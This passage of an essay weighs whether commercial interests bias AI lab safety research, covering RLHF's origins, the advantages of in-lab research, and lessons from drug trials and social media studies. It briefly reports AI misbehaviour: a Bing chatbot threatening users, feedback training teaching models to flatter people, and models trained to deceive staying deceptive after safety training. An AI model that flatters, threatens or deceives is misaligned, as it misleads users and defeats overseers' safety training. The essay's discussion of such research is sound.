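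The best evidence about RLHF's share came from comparing two OpenAI models. Christiano saw only modest differences between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. But text-davinci-002 had already learned to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated most highly, so the comparison shows the value of adding reinforcement learning but leaves out much of the value of human feedback.

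Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also discussed Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023. The critic thought it had failed because Microsoft trained it without RLHF. The comparison would be useful if true, but the critic was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

They also disagreed about who would have developed RLHF otherwise. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that RLHF would help commercialise AI. This is a fair objection, because Schulman's plans are weak evidence of what companies without safety researchers would have done.

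Another commenter thought that Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad, if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way can matter a lot. He was right, but by the same reasoning, RLHF's commercial effects count even if his work brought it forward by only a year.

Christiano's case that others would eventually have found RLHF is stronger than his case that it mattered little commercially, since InstructGPT had already shown in 2022 how much human feedback could improve a product. Still, nothing in this history suggests that OpenAI pushed its researchers towards RLHF in 2017 for profit. The company seems to have shaped the field more subtly, by expanding the work after it proved useful.

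### The case for research inside labs

Only the companies can see how millions of people use their models, which answers cause trouble and what the training data contained. They also have much more money than academic researchers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

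Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of some company research. One pointed out that companies have a business reason to make their models look extremely robust. But the study also stressed the companies' access to data and their talented researchers. Another participant thought AI safety researchers might be prejudiced against traditional academia.

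Lab researchers can also get their methods into products. OpenAI used RLHF on models it was already selling, while a university group may invent a better way to train a chatbot and never persuade a company to try it. Lab research is therefore more likely to reduce harm soon, if the method works.

Some of the labs' papers are bad publicity for the labs' own methods. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models. Anthropic's researchers found that training on human feedback can teach models to flatter people. They also showed that models they had trained to deceive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a DeepMind report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, in which the team said it was giving work on the tool lower priority.

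These papers are good evidence that the labs do not simply suppress bad news. However, most of them criticise methods that several companies use, so they do little to help a competitor. A lab would give stronger evidence of independence if it regularly published serious faults in its own current products before outsiders found them. Anthropic has come closer to this by reporting how criminals used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware, though it could also present those reports as proof that its monitoring worked.

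### Lessons from drugs and social media

Medicine has the best evidence that company money can affect results. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found that company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. The sponsored studies generally did no worse on standard checks of research methods. Bias can enter before a trial, for instance when a company chooses to compare its drug with a weak alternative, or afterwards, when it leaves a disappointing trial unpublished.

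Social media research offers a closer comparison, because the concern there is which questions get studied. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the research it examined had ties to industry. These ties were especially common in work on why people share misinformation and rare in work on how the platforms operate. Research on the platforms is more likely to reveal harm from the companies' designs than research that focuses on users' choices. The companies might have directed researchers towards studying users, or funded people who already did.

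The size of these effects is a poor guide to AI safety research. A drug company nearly always wants its trial to show that the drug works, but an AI lab can sometimes benefit from showing that its model is dangerous. Such a result may make the model look powerful, support the lab's call for regulation or strengthen its reputation for honesty. This makes it hard to say which results count as favourable, so a simple comparison of lab and university papers could miss the bias or identify it in the wrong papers.

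Safety researchers at labs are employees, while much of the concern about social media research involves outside academics with company ties. Employees are easier for a company to steer, but their ties are also easier for readers to identify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this by putting an asterisk beside references that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work at one. A university paper gets no asterisk if exactly half its authors work at a lab, or if it depended on free access to a lab's models.

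Medicine also has public registries that list many trials before their results are known, so researchers can look for trials that never produced a paper. AI labs have no comparable public registry of safety experiments. A registry could keep dangerous details confidential and still let an auditor check whether embarrassing results were less likely to be published.
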